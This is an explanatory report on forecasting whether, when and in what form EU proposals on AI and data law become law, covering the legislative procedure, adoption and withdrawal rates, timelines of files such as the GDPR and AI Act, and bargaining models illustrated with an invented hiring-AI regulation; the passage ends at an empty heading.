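# Forecasting the Outcomes of EU Negotiations over AI and Data Law

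## How does a proposal become EU law, and what is there to forecast?

The European Union (EU) makes most of its laws, including those on artificial intelligence and personal data, through the ordinary legislative procedure, formerly called codecision. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes a proposal. It becomes law only if the European Parliament, which has 720 directly elected members, and the Council, which is made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, approve an identical text. A forecaster can ask whether the proposal will pass, when it will pass, or what the law will contain, and these questions need different kinds of answer.

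Suppose, for example, that the Commission proposes a regulation on AI software that screens job applicants. Its central clause, Article 5, requires developers who sell systems to large employers to have an independent auditor test those systems for discrimination. Other articles set up a public register of systems and require employers to tell applicants about the software.

### From the proposal to two mandates

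The Commission has a near-monopoly on starting the procedure. Parliament, the Council or a million citizens signing a petition can ask for a law, but the Commission may decline if it gives reasons. According to the European Parliament's *Handbook on the Ordinary Legislative Procedure* (2020), the Commission sends its text to Parliament and the Council at the same time, and also to the national parliaments, which have eight weeks to object that the matter should be decided at national level. If a third of them object, the Commission must review the proposal, though it may keep it unchanged. Except in urgent cases, Parliament's committee cannot hold its final vote before the eight weeks end.

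That committee does most of Parliament's work on the file. Its coordinators, one from each political group, assign the proposal to a group, which names a rapporteur. The rapporteur drafts Parliament's position and later leads its negotiators. According to the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*, the remaining groups appoint shadow rapporteurs, who follow the file and speak for their groups. The rapporteur's draft report proposes amendments, other members add theirs, and the committee votes. If a majority of the committee's members also decides to open negotiations, the report becomes Parliament's negotiating mandate, unless the full Parliament objects.

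Parliament's plenary hardly ever overturns a committee's negotiating mandate. A tenth of the members can force a vote on one, but Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, counts 187 such mandates in the 2019–2024 term, of which opponents challenged 20 and overturned none. When a mandate takes this route, the committee's text is therefore almost always Parliament's opening position. Parliament used another route 93 times in the same term, in which the plenary votes on the text and can still amend it.

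The Council works on three levels. A working party of national experts goes through the technical questions and passes the sensitive ones up to Coreper, the committee of the governments' ambassadors in Brussels, which prepares the ministers' meetings. One country holds the Council presidency for six months at a time, chairs all three levels and negotiates with Parliament for the Council. The ministers can agree on a general approach, which serves as the Council's mandate. It has no legal force as a first-reading position, according to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, but it gives Parliament an idea of the governments' position.

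The voting rule behind that line is the qualified majority. At least 55% of the member states (15 of 27) must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. Sixteen governments with 60% of the population would normally fall short. Any thirteen governments can block a text, and so can a smaller group of at least four if they represent more than 35% of the population. The Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* notes that an abstention has the effect of a vote against, so a government that abstains on the hiring regulation because its coalition parties disagree helps the opponents.

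The voting threshold also depends on whether the Commission accepts a change. Under *Article 293* of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council can amend a Commission proposal only unanimously, except in the late stages of the procedure and on budgetary matters. The Commission may alter its own proposal at any time until the Council has acted. If it adds a change to Article 5 to its proposal, a qualified majority can pass the new version, but if it refuses, a single government can block the change. The Commission usually gives way. Poptcheva (2015), in *The European Commission's right to withdraw a legislative proposal*, notes that it often amends its proposals implicitly, by accepting what Parliament has asked for at first reading. Still, a forecast that counts only governments and members of Parliament leaves out an institution that can raise the number of states required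 from 15 to 27.

### Trilogue, formal votes and failure

Once both mandates exist, negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission meet behind closed doors in trilogues, informal meetings that the EU treaties do not mention. They work from a table with four columns, one for each institution's position and one for the compromise. Del Monte counts 973 of these meetings in the 2019–2024 term. Parliament and the Council concluded 118 of 415 files without any trilogues, and many of those files were urgent measures or texts that only codified existing law.

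A successful trilogue ends in a provisional agreement, which is not yet binding. The committee in Parliament votes on it as a whole, then the plenary votes, and the Council approves it by qualified majority. Members may table amendments in the plenary, but any amendment that passed would send the text back to the Council for renegotiation. EU judges observed in a 2018 ruling that most trilogue deals go through without substantial change. The provisional agreement is therefore the most informative event for a forecaster, and forecasting the outcome is much easier the day after it than the day after the Commission announces the proposal.

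The treaty allows up to three readings and sets no deadline for the first. At second reading, Parliament and the Council each have three months, plus one month if either asks for it, and Parliament needs an absolute majority of its members, 361 votes, to reject or amend the Council's position. If Parliament takes no decision in that time, the law passes in the Council's wording under Article 294(7) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020). If the two still disagree after second reading, a Conciliation Committee has six weeks, or eight with an extension, to agree on a joint text. If it doesn't, the proposal fails.

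These later stages have fallen out of use. In the 2019–2024 term, Parliament and the Council concluded 86% of the adopted files at first reading and the rest at early second reading, where Parliament approves a Council position that the two have already agreed. Proposals therefore stall at first reading, the only stage without deadlines. Poptcheva points out that pending proposals lapse at the end of a term in many national parliaments, but EU law has no such rule. Instead, an incoming Commission reviews its predecessor's unfinished proposals and may withdraw some of them.

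The Commission can also withdraw a proposal in the middle of a negotiation. The leading case on this concerned emergency loans and grants to non-EU countries in financial trouble. Parliament and the Council had been passing a separate law for every country that needed help. The Commission found this too slow and proposed a framework under which it would take each decision itself. In trilogue, Parliament and the Council agreed to keep legislating case by case. The Commission withdrew the proposal in May 2013, and the Council sued, arguing that an unrestricted right of withdrawal would amount to a veto over any compromise the Commission disliked.

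In *Council v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice of the EU upheld the withdrawal but set limits on the power. The Commission has no general veto, but it may withdraw a proposal if a planned amendment would prevent the proposal from achieving its objectives and so "deprives it of its raison d'être". It must first take account of the concerns behind the amendment, and it must give its reasons and support them with evidence if challenged. It can withdraw a proposal only until the Council has acted. In this case the Council had not yet acted, although the negotiators were close to finalising a deal. Some risk of withdrawal therefore remains until the formal votes, and it is largest for compromises that would defeat the proposal's main purpose.

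### Adoption, date and content

In the case of the hiring regulation, Parliament wants the independent audit and would extend it to every system on the market. Most governments think audits are too expensive and would have developers test their own software instead. In trilogue, the presidency and the rapporteur agree to replace the audit in Article 5 with a duty of self-testing, and in return the Council accepts a more detailed public register. The Commission complains but does not withdraw the proposal, and both institutions approve the text.

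"Will the proposal survive?" can mean either "will it be adopted?" or "will a particular clause become law?", and the two can have different probabilities. Suppose the EU adopts a regulation under the Commission's original title but without the proposed audit clause. A forecaster who put 90% on adoption did well, but a company that hired auditors because of that forecast prepared for a duty that never became law. If the clause had a 50% chance of surviving, given adoption, the chance of an audit duty becoming law was only 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%.

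Forecasters therefore need to define survival before they estimate its probability. Under the loosest definition, a proposal survives if the procedure the Commission started produces any law. A stricter definition requires the final text to contain a clause named in advance. Survival can also be treated as a matter of degree, measured by how far the final text is from the proposal. Choosing the clause in advance can be hard because the parties may disagree about which one is central. In the loans case, the Council's side argued that the article on who decides was secondary and that the rest of the proposal still served its purpose without it. The Commission called the article essential, and the Court agreed with the Commission.

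Outcomes are often more mixed than the deletion of a clause. *Resolving Controversy in the European Union* (Thomson, 2011) describes a 2005 proposal to open the market for payment services, such as credit and debit cards, to firms other than banks. The United Kingdom and like-minded governments supported it, while France and its allies wanted stricter entry rules. The final law met French concerns and still liberalised the market. Describing that result as "adopted" is correct but leaves out the compromise.

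The date needs the same care. Gill, Albaladejo and colleagues (2024), in *Examples of Parliament's impact*, put the average time from the Commission's proposal to the signature of the law at about 22 months, long enough for a file to pass through four or five Council presidencies. That average leaves out proposals that were never signed, including any that have sat untouched for five years, so it is too optimistic for a proposal that is still pending. A forecast also has to specify which event counts as agreement. Suppose the negotiators on the hiring regulation strike their deal in June, Parliament votes in October, the Council votes in November, and the two presidents sign in December. At the end of September there would be a provisional agreement but no law, so a forecast of "agreed by the end of September" could be judged right or wrong. The first reading has no time limit, so a question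 about adoption that doesn't include a deadline may never resolve to "no". Most usable forecasts therefore give the probability that a given proposal becomes law by a given day.

### Placing a dispute on a scale

Content is the hardest target to measure because a legal text is not a number. Researchers therefore break a proposal into separate disputes and place the possible outcomes of each on an issue scale from 0 to 100. The ends of the scale are the most extreme outcomes that any participant wants or that could happen. Thomson and Stokman illustrate the method in *Research design* with a dispute over health warnings on tobacco. The small warnings under existing law were at one end of the scale, very large warnings in very strong language were at the other, and intermediate options were in between.

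For the audit dispute in the invented regulation, the scale might look like this.

| Point | Outcome | Whose position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No new testing duty | The law as it stands |
| 30 | Developers test their own systems | Council |
| 70 | An independent auditor tests systems sold to large employers | Commission |
| 100 | An independent auditor tests every system | Parliament |

The final text ends up at 30. Zero is the reference point in this example, meaning what happens if the negotiators reach no agreement. If an older law already required some testing and the Commission proposed to relax it, the reference point could instead be in the middle of the line, with some participants wanting more testing than the older law required and others wanting less.

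The hiring regulation would need a second scale for the register and perhaps a third for the notice to applicants. That number is typical. *A new dataset on legislative decision-making in the European Union* (Arregui and Perarnaud), which covers 1999 to 2019, records 363 disputed issues across 141 proposals, an average of between two and three each. The dataset is part of the long-running Decision-making in the European Union (DEU) project. The project's newest instalment, *DEU IV* (Bicchi and Arregui, 2026), covers 113 issues from the 2019–2024 term and draws on interviews with 119 policy experts, supplemented with documents and amendments.

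The numbers depend heavily on judgement. Another expert might put self-testing at 20 instead of 30, or think the step from self-testing to an outside auditor is so large that everything short of an outside auditor belongs near zero. The scale also assumes that the forecaster has identified the dispute in advance. If the negotiators invent a different kind of solution, such as a public subsidy for audits instead of a duty, it can't be placed accurately on the scale.

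### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for predictions on issue scales is the mean absolute error, the average distance in points between prediction and outcome, whether the prediction was too high or too low. If a model predicts 55 for the audit, 60 for the register and 90 for the notice to applicants, and the outcomes are 30, 70 and 100, the errors are 25, 10 and 10 points, and the mean absolute error is 15.

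Mean absolute error = (25 + 10 + 10) / 3 = 15 points.

Lower scores are better, but a score of 15 means little without a baseline. A forecaster who answered 50 every time would have missed by 20, 20 and 50, an average of 30, so the model did better than a constant guess. Over many issues whose outcomes are spread evenly along the scale, always answering 50 misses by 25 points on average. The score also weights all issues equally. A forecast that was exactly right about the register and the notice but 45 points off on the audit would also score 15, though it would be less useful to a company deciding whether to hire auditors.

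Forecasts of adoption are probabilities, so they need a different measure. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A forecaster who gives the hiring regulation an 80% chance of becoming law by the end of next year scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't.

Brier score = (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it does, and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

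The Brier score is averaged over many forecasts, and lower is better, with 0 being perfect. Because errors are squared, confident mistakes raise the score disproportionately. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, but that is a poor benchmark for legislation because "yes" and "no" are rarely equally common. If nine proposals in ten passed, a forecaster who knew nothing about any of them and said 90% each time would score 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81, or 0.09. A model of EU lawmaking with a Brier score of 0.09 would therefore be no improvement on the base rate, despite scoring well below 0.25.

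## How often do Commission proposals become law, and how much of them survives?

Roughly nine in ten Commission proposals that reach an outcome become law. That share has been stable for decades, but it excludes pending proposals, and a forecaster cannot know whether a pending proposal will ever reach an outcome.

The latest full count comes from the European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*, an activity report on the 2019–2024 term. Parliament inherited 130 unfinished files in 2019 and the Commission added 468 proposals, so 598 files were in play. By the end of the term 415 had become law, the Commission had withdrawn 43, and around 120 were still pending. (These outcomes fall about 20 short of 598, probably because the counts come from different registers and stop on different days.)

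Of all files under consideration during the term, 69% became law before it ended, 7% were withdrawn and 20% remained open. Of the 458 files that were either adopted or withdrawn, 91% became law. Dividing the 415 laws by the 468 new proposals to get an adoption rate of 89% is a mistake, because many of those laws were proposed before 2019.

Older data show a similar adoption rate. Häge's *The European Union Policy-Making Dataset* covers 7,503 proposals from 1976 to 2007, of which 89% were adopted, 8% were withdrawn, and just under 2% were still pending in 2010. Most of the proposals went through an older procedure in which Parliament only gave an opinion, so the similarity to today's rate may be partly coincidence.

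Open rejection is rare. In the 2019–2024 term, Parliament voted down two proposals in plenary, one on pesticides and one on fishing in the southern Indian Ocean. Governments in the Council more often caused problems late in the process, holding up or refusing negotiated deals on at least six files. They eventually agreed on five, usually after further talks. On corporate due diligence, for example, a qualified majority formed only after Parliament accepted a narrower scope. On the sixth file, about social security for people who move between EU countries, the governments' ambassadors rejected provisional agreements in 2019 and again in 2021, and the file was still open in 2024. Negotiators concluded about 300 files through trilogues in that term, so about 2% ran into trouble after a provisional agreement and well under 1% failed outright.

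The stage at which a law passes is now easy to predict. Parliament and the Council finished 28% of adopted files at first reading in 1999–2004 and 72% in the next term. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025), the share peaked at 89% in 2014–2019. It fell to 86% in the latest term because the outgoing Parliament had already voted on spending programmes in the EU's long-term budget before the 2019 election. These programmes accounted for nearly all of the 60 early second-reading files.

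### How long adoption takes

Laws signed in the 2019–2024 term took an average of 20 months from proposal to signature. Parliament used its urgent procedure 61 times, mostly for measures on Brexit, COVID-19 and Ukraine, and those files took less than two months on average. Excluding them raises the average to 24 months, which is the better starting point for an ordinary AI or data proposal. First-reading files took an average of 17 months (20 without the urgent ones), and early second-reading files took 39. First-reading files took 18 months in the previous term, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024), so their pace has hardly changed.

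*Essays on legislative decision-making in the European Union* (Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi, 2025) breaks duration down further, using 1,154 Council decisions from 2010 to 2021. The 968 proposals with complete dates took an average of 586 days, or about 19 months.

| Type of file | Average days to signature |
|---|---|
| Concluded at first reading (820 files) | 502 |
| Concluded at second reading (142 files) | 1,055 |
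| Regulations | 555 |
| Directives | 759 |
| Justice and home affairs | 724 |
| Internal market | 607 |

Regulations apply directly in every member state, while directives set goals that each country writes into its own law. The 200-day difference in how long they take is large enough to matter in a forecast. The number of outside bodies that give opinions on a proposal, such as the European Central Bank or the EU's data protection supervisor, also matters. Files with no opinions took 440 days, and files with opinions from two bodies took 772. The opinions may not cause much of the delay, because broad and complicated proposals attract more of them.

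The dataset contains only concluded proposals, so it cannot be used to calculate an adoption rate. Sorting the proposals by starting date would also make recent ones look fast, because a proposal from 2020 could enter the data only if it passed by the end of 2021. Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi therefore sorts them by year of signature and finds no clear trend over the period.

### The chance after two years

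How long a proposal has been pending is evidence about its chances of becoming law. Häge's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the wait matters. Of 189 proposals from 2004, 170 had become law by 2010, the Commission had withdrawn 11, and 8 were still pending.

Three-quarters of the 181 finished files had reached their outcome within 692 days, a little under two years. About 53 files were still open at that point: about 45 that finished later and 8 that never finished. If all 11 withdrawals came later, about 34 of the 53 went on to become law.

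On the day of proposal: 170 / 189 = 90%.

After about two years: (45 − 11) / (45 + 8) = 34 / 53 = 64%.

The second figure would be higher if some withdrawals came early, and would reach 85% if all of them did. The true figure is probably nearer the low end, since the Commission mostly withdraws old proposals.

A file's chances can fall in this way even if nothing has gone wrong with it. On the assumption above, 136 of the 170 successes had left the pool by the two-year mark, while all of the failures were still in it. The remaining files therefore had a lower success rate than the original group, and a forecaster who knows only that a file is still pending should use that lower rate.

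Two years without adoption is weaker evidence of failure under the ordinary legislative procedure, which is slower than most of the procedures in Häge's data. If 90 of 100 ordinary proposals eventually pass, and 40% of those 90 need more than two years, then 36 of them are still open at that point, alongside the 10 that will fail. A proposal still open after two years then has a 36 / 46, or 78%, chance of adoption. The 40% is a guess, but an average duration of 24 months makes it plausible.

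Some very old proposals do pass. The directive on women on company boards was blocked in the Council for ten years before negotiators agreed on it in June 2022. Such a case counts as "ever adopted", but it would have counted as not adopted in almost any forecast with a deadline.

### Why proposals fail

*Responsive Withdrawal?* (Reh, Bressanelli and Koop, 2020) examines which proposals the Commission chooses to withdraw. The Commission announces planned withdrawals in its annual work programme, usually published in October. The paper covers 1,288 files under the ordinary legislative procedure between 2006 and 2018. It counts each file once for every year in which the Commission could have announced its withdrawal, which gives 3,681 observations. The Commission announced 151 withdrawals, so a pending file had a 4% chance of appearing on the list in an average year, and about 12% of the files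 appeared on it at some point. All but eight of the announced withdrawals went ahead.

A file's age was by far the strongest predictor of an announcement. Each additional year on the agenda multiplied the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by about 1.8. Other things being equal, a file with a 3% risk in its second year would have a risk of about 5% in its third, 9% in its fourth and 15% in its fifth.

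Several other factors had much smaller effects. Announcements were more likely when more Europeans called EU membership a bad thing, and less likely for complex proposals. The political calendar had an effect of about the same size. The odds were 3.5 to 5 times as high in the first and last years of a Commission's term as in the years between, because a new Commission clears out its predecessor's files and an outgoing one clears out its own. Proposals that changed the substance of the law had less than half the odds of purely technical ones, so some of the 12% consists of technical proposals that nobody contested. Files on migration, asylum, budgets and economic governance had roughly double the odds of other files, and heavy press coverage was associated with lower odds.

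*The imperfect agenda-setter* (Boranbay-Akan, König and Osnabrügge, 2017) instead attributes failure to uncertainty about the pivotal actor, meaning the government or member of Parliament whose support decides whether there is a majority. In this account, the Commission writes a proposal to suit that actor but has to guess who it will be when the vote comes. An election can bring in a different government, and a change of procedure can shift power from one institution to another. The study covered all codecision proposals from November 1993 to December 2009, counted withdrawals as failures, and found that both electoral and procedural uncertainty helped to explain the failures.

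The later data support this account only weakly. Reh and colleagues found no relationship between national elections and withdrawal announcements, and only a borderline one between announcements and the ideological distance between the pivotal actors. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Reh and colleagues looked at announcements instead of withdrawals and counted elections in all member states. Still, for a forecast today, the age of the proposal and the point in the Commission's term look like safer predictors than the national election calendar.

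### Eight digital files

The main AI and data laws of the past fifteen years vary widely in speed.

| File | Subject | Proposed | Provisional agreement | Outcome | Months from proposal to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Personal data | Jan 2012 | Dec 2015 | Signed Apr 2016 | 51 |
| ePrivacy Regulation | Confidentiality of communications, cookies | Jan 2017 | None | Withdrawal announced Feb 2025 | 97 |
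| Data Governance Act | Data sharing | Nov 2020 | Nov 2021 | Signed May 2022 | 18 |
| Digital Markets Act | Competition and large platforms | Dec 2020 | Mar 2022 | Signed Sept 2022 | 21 |
| Digital Services Act | Online content and platforms | Dec 2020 | Apr 2022 | Signed Oct 2022 | 22 |
| AI Act | Development and use of AI | Apr 2021 | Dec 2023 | Signed June 2024 | 38 |
| Data Act | Access to data from connected products | Feb 2022 | June 2023 | Signed Dec 2023 | 22 |
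| AI Liability Directive | Compensation for harm caused by AI | Sept 2022 | None | Withdrawal announced Feb 2025 | 28 |

Six of the eight proposals became law, but that share is not a base rate because these are well-known files, not a random sample. Their dates are more useful for forecasting. Four of the six laws took between 18 and 22 months, slightly less than the 24-month average for non-urgent files, while the GDPR and the AI Act took much longer. The time from provisional agreement to signature varied far less than the earlier stages, at about six months for five of the laws and four months for the GDPR. Once there is a provisional agreement, a forecaster can date the law to within a few months.

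The two failed proposals had little in common except how they ended. The Commission proposed the ePrivacy Regulation in January 2017 to replace a 2002 directive, and wanted it to apply from the same day as the GDPR, in May 2018. Parliament had its negotiating mandate by October 2017, but national governments could not agree on how far companies could use data about people's communications and devices. In November 2019 their ambassadors rejected a compromise from the Finnish presidency, and the Council agreed on a mandate only in February 2021, under the ninth presidency to handle the file. Trilogues began that spring but never produced a deal.

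The AI Liability Directive never reached trilogue. It would have helped people harmed by an AI system win compensation by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 together with a revision of the EU's product liability rules. The legislators dealt with the revision first and adopted it in October 2024, when neither Parliament nor the Council had yet adopted a mandate on the AI Liability Directive. The revised rules made clear that software counts as a product, which weakened the case for a second law, although the two covered different kinds of claim.

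On 11 February 2025 the Commission published its work programme for the year, which listed both files among 37 pending proposals it intended to withdraw. Its main reason for each was that it foresaw no agreement, and it added that technology and newer laws had made the ePrivacy proposal outdated. It formally withdrew both later in 2025.

The timing of the withdrawals fits the pattern Reh and colleagues found, since a new Commission had taken office in December 2024. At eight years old, the ePrivacy Regulation was an obvious candidate for withdrawal, although it had survived the change of Commission in 2019. But the AI Liability Directive was just over two years old, and a forecaster relying on age alone would have thought it fairly safe.

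The stage a file had reached would have been a better guide, though not a perfect one. *Ninth parliamentary term recap* (Pliauskaite, 2024) listed 17 digital and data files in July 2024, classing nine as completed, five as ongoing and three as uncertain. Four of the five ongoing files became law by the end of 2025. Parliament had already approved three of those at first reading, and Parliament and the Council both had negotiating mandates on the fourth. The uncertain files included the ePrivacy Regulation and the AI Liability Directive. The recap wrongly lists the ePrivacy file as having no official negotiating position on either side. Both institutions had mandates and had met in trilogues, but the mandates were more than three years old and had not led to a deal, which was a bad sign.

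### How much of the text survives

A proposal can pass and still lose most of what the Commission wanted. Researchers measure this across many laws by comparing the text of each proposal with the final act. *Legislative amendments and informal politics in the European Union* (Cross and Hermansson, 2017) uses the minimum edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other.

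The invented hiring regulation includes the nine-word sentence "An independent auditor shall test the system every year." If the final law has "The developer shall test the system every year" instead, the distance is 3 (two replacements and one deletion), or a third of the original length. If the negotiators keep the auditor but change "every year" to "at least once in each calendar year", the distance is 6 (one replacement and five insertions). The second change therefore counts as twice as large, even though it leaves the duty almost as it was and the first abolishes the independent audit.

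Edit distance therefore measures how much text the legislators rewrote and is only a loose guide to how much policy they changed. A count of changed words also cannot show how much an addition matters, such as the rules on general-purpose AI models that the legislators added to the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. The method's advantage is that a computer can compare thousands of texts in the same way, whereas the issue scales used in the DEU project depend on interviews about each dispute.

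Rauh (2021), in *One agenda-setter or many?*, applied the method to 2,237 Commission proposals and the resulting laws between 1994 and 2016. The amount of change depended partly on which Commission department, or Directorate-General, had written the proposal. Text was more likely to survive when the department had more legislative experience and when the Commission had coordinated the draft smoothly among its departments. Simpler proposals and those in which Parliament had a smaller role also tended to change less.

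Most major AI and data proposals are complex, and Parliament has full powers over them. Each of these conditions tends to reduce how much of the Commission's text survives, so a forecaster should expect heavy rewriting even when adoption looks likely. Rauh's sample consists of adopted laws, so the results describe survival only among proposals that passed. Such a sample would exclude the AI Liability Directive, none of which became law.

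### The proposals that nobody made

All these rates cover only proposals the Commission chose to make. It talks to governments and members of Parliament before it publishes a proposal, and has little reason to spend years on one they will reject. Political scientists call this selection by anticipation.

Häge and Toshkov (2011), in *Anticipating Resistance*, use a simple model to explain when the Commission makes a proposal. Policies lie on a line from 0 (no European integration) to 100 (full integration), and the Commission wants a high number. The government whose vote it needs wants a policy as close to 40 as possible. If existing law is at 20, that government will accept anything between 20 and 60, so the Commission proposes a new law. If existing law is at 50, the government will accept only a move towards less integration. The Commission prefers the existing law, so it proposes nothing,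 and no failed proposal appears in the statistics.

If an election replaces that government with one that prefers 60, the new government will accept moves from 50 up to 70, and the Commission will make a proposal it would have withheld a year earlier. The model therefore implies that friendlier governments lead to more proposals, but not necessarily to a higher success rate.

Häge and Toshkov tested this using the number of directives that the Commission proposed between 1976 and 2003. The Commission proposed more of them when the governments in the Council were more favourable to integration, but the growth of Parliament's powers over the period made no difference to the number. The evidence has to be indirect because no one can count the proposals that the Commission abandoned before publishing them. Pourebrahimi Andouhjerdi offers the same explanation for why rejections were rare in the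 later period.

The nine-in-ten success rate depends on which laws the Commission chooses to propose. Suppose it has 100 ideas for laws, half with a 95% chance of passing and half with a 30% chance. Its success rate would be 95% if it proposed only the first half, and 62.5% if it proposed them all. The nine-in-ten figure is therefore right for proposals that the Commission has screened in the usual way, but too high for one that it makes mainly to keep a political promise, or in a hurry before it has sounded out the governments.

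The same problem affects the studies of surviving text. The blog post *European Commission's Agenda-setting Influence* raises the question of whether the Commission can claim independent influence if it has to tailor its proposals to what Parliament and the Council will accept. A conference paper, *Agenda-setting, concession-trading or problem-solving?*, separates three ways in which the legislators' wishes can get into a law: the Commission anticipates them in its draft, Parliament and the Council trade concessions, or the negotiators come up with something new. Comparing the proposal with the final act can detect only the second and third. If the Commission dropped an audit clause before publication because it knew governments would strike it out, the comparison would show a text that survived intact.

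For a forecaster, it doesn't matter much who deserves the credit. The proposal already contains the Commission's best guess, at publication, about what will pass, and objections well known by then have probably shaped the text. But the Commission can't take later events into account. When it proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022, it could not know that the legislators would settle the product liability rules first, or that a new Commission would look for proposals to drop.

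## How do bargaining models turn positions into a predicted outcome?

Comparing a proposal with the final law shows how far the text moved, but only after negotiations end. To forecast the content of a law, researchers need a model that converts what the participants want into a point on the issue scale. They have built about a dozen such models for the EU, and their predictions for the same dispute can differ widely.

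Consider again the invented hiring regulation, this time its public register. A position of 0 means no register, which is also the reference point, and 100 means developers must publish full test results for every system they sell. The Commission has proposed 90, and the other participants' positions are as follows.

| Actor | Position | Power | Actor salience | Power × salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
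| Council bloc A | 100 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Council bloc B | 50 | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Council bloc C | 20 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Parliament | 80 | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

The power of each of the three blocs of governments is its number of votes. Passing a text in the Council takes 6 of the 8 votes, which only A and B can reach as a pair. Actor salience, meaning how much a negotiator cares about this issue relative to others, runs from 0 to 1.

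*Institutional realism and bargaining models* (Achen 2006) divides political decisions into two stages. The participants first bargain with few rules, then vote under formal ones. Bargaining models assume that the talks determine the outcome, while procedural models assume that the voting rules do. *Evidence with insight* (Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén 2006) adds mixed models, in which the participants make some deals informally and the rules settle the rest. *The European Union Decides* (Thomson, Stokman and colleagues) tested all three kinds of model on the same EU decisions.

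### Averaging the positions

The simplest forecast is the plain mean of the positions.

Mean = (100 + 50 + 20 + 80) / 4 = 62.5.

The mean treats all four participants as equally powerful and equally interested. It also leaves out the Commission, on the view that it has no vote. Counting the Commission as a fifth participant would raise the mean to 68.

The compromise model predicts that the outcome will be the weighted average of the actors' positions, where each actor's weight is its power multiplied by its salience, or interest in the issue. Dijkstra, Van Assen and Stokman (2008), in *Outcomes of Collective Decisions With Externalities Predicted*, use it as the baseline that any more elaborate model has to beat.

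Compromise = sum of (power × salience × position) / sum of (power × salience)

= (150 + 120 + 40 + 288) / (1.5 + 2.4 + 2.0 + 3.6) = 598 / 9.5 = 62.9.

The result is close to the plain mean only because Parliament's large weight raises the average about as much as bloc A's low interest lowers it. If A cared as much as C does, its weight would double to 3.0 and the prediction would rise to 748 / 11, or 68.0. An actor's share of the total weight determines how much a change in its position moves the prediction. Parliament has 38% of the weight, so the prediction moves by 0.38 points for each point that Parliament moves.

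Bloc C counts even though A and B can outvote it. Schneider and colleagues explain this by a norm of consensus, the belief within the EU institutions that decisions should be unanimous even where a majority would do. Alliances also change from one file to the next. A single line of conflict accounts for only about a third of the variation in the actors' positions, so a government in the majority on one file will probably soon need help from those it could outvote. It therefore makes concessions to those who care most and expects the same treatment later.

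Garcia Perez de Leon (2011), in *Does Implicit Voting Matter?*, objects that this leaves out the threat of a vote. Council presidencies rarely call one, but negotiators still count the likely votes. A Dutch representative compared qualified-majority voting to a "sword of Damocles hanging above the negotiation table". In the paper's alternative model, the participants form the most compact winning coalition, the one whose members are on average closest to their shared compromise. In the example, A, B and Parliament can pass the law without C, and their weighted average is 558 / 7.5, or 74.4. They are on average 18.5 points from that outcome, whereas all four actors are on average 27.5 points from their compromise of 62.9. The smaller coalition is more compact, so the prediction rises by more than 11 points.

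The voting rule can also enter the compromise model through the measure of power. Most applications to the EU use the Shapley-Shubik index instead of raw votes. To calculate it, a researcher lists every order in which the actors could join a coalition and counts how often each actor turns a losing coalition into a winning one. In the example's Council, A and B each do so in three of the six possible orders, and C never does. If Parliament must also consent, A, B and Parliament each have a third of the power and C has none.

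Compromise with index power = (0.5 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 + 0.9 × 80) / (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.9) = 162 / 2.2 = 73.6.

With 27 governments, every country has some power under the index, so the effect is less drastic in practice. But forecasters still have to choose how to measure power, and two who agree on everyone's position can make different predictions because they measured power differently.

An average also does badly on yes-or-no questions. Of the 162 issues in the first DEU dataset, 33 had only two possible positions. If the dispute were whether to have a register at all, 62.9 would not be a possible outcome, and the forecaster could read it only as leaning towards yes.

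### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed a different rule in 1950 for negotiations in which everyone must consent. Each participant's gain from an outcome is measured against having no agreement, and the rule selects the outcome for which the product of these gains is largest. The product is zero if anyone gains nothing, and the solution never leaves a participant worse off than having no agreement.

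In a simple version, each actor's loss equals the distance between its position and the outcome. With no register, bloc C is 20 points from its position, so it gains from any outcome below 40 and loses from any above. For an outcome p between 20 and 40, C gains 40 − p. The other three all want at least 50, so each gains p.

Product of gains = p × p × p × (40 − p).

The product is 160,000 at 20, 270,000 at 30 and about 214,000 at 35. It peaks at 30.

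Researchers usually assume that an actor's loss grows with the square of the distance between its position and the outcome, so each further point it concedes hurts more than the one before. The actor's gain is then the squared distance from its position to the reference point minus the squared distance from its position to the outcome.

Gain = (0 − position)² − (outcome − position)².

The product of these gains is largest at about 30.4. At that point A gains roughly 5,156, B 2,116, C 292 and Parliament 3,940. C's small gain limits the outcome, because a much higher outcome would eliminate that gain.

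Bargaining models can represent differences in power as exponents. In *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, Schneider, Finke and Bailer use each actor's capabilities as the exponent on its gain before multiplying the gains together, so a strong actor's gain has more influence on where the product peaks. Using power × salience as the exponent moves the solution in the example from 30.4 to about 31.3. The shift is small because C still refuses anything beyond 40, whatever its weight.

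Multiplying an actor's gains by a fixed weight does not change the predicted outcome. If a forecaster doubles bloc A's gain at every possible outcome, every product of gains doubles, and the same outcome still has the largest product. The salience formula printed in *Bargaining Power in the European Union* multiplies gains in this way, so on a single issue it predicts the same outcome as a formula without salience. Salience can change the prediction if it weights several issues against one another within an actor's total gain, and the paper describes the purpose of salience as allowing deals across issues.

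The Nash solution depends heavily on the reference point. Suppose an older law already required a modest register at 30. C, at 20, would want less and everyone else would want more, so no change could benefit all four and the prediction would stay at 30. The same happens whenever existing law lies between the participants' positions. The compromise model would still give 62.9, because its formula does not include the reference point.

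### What happens when failure is expensive

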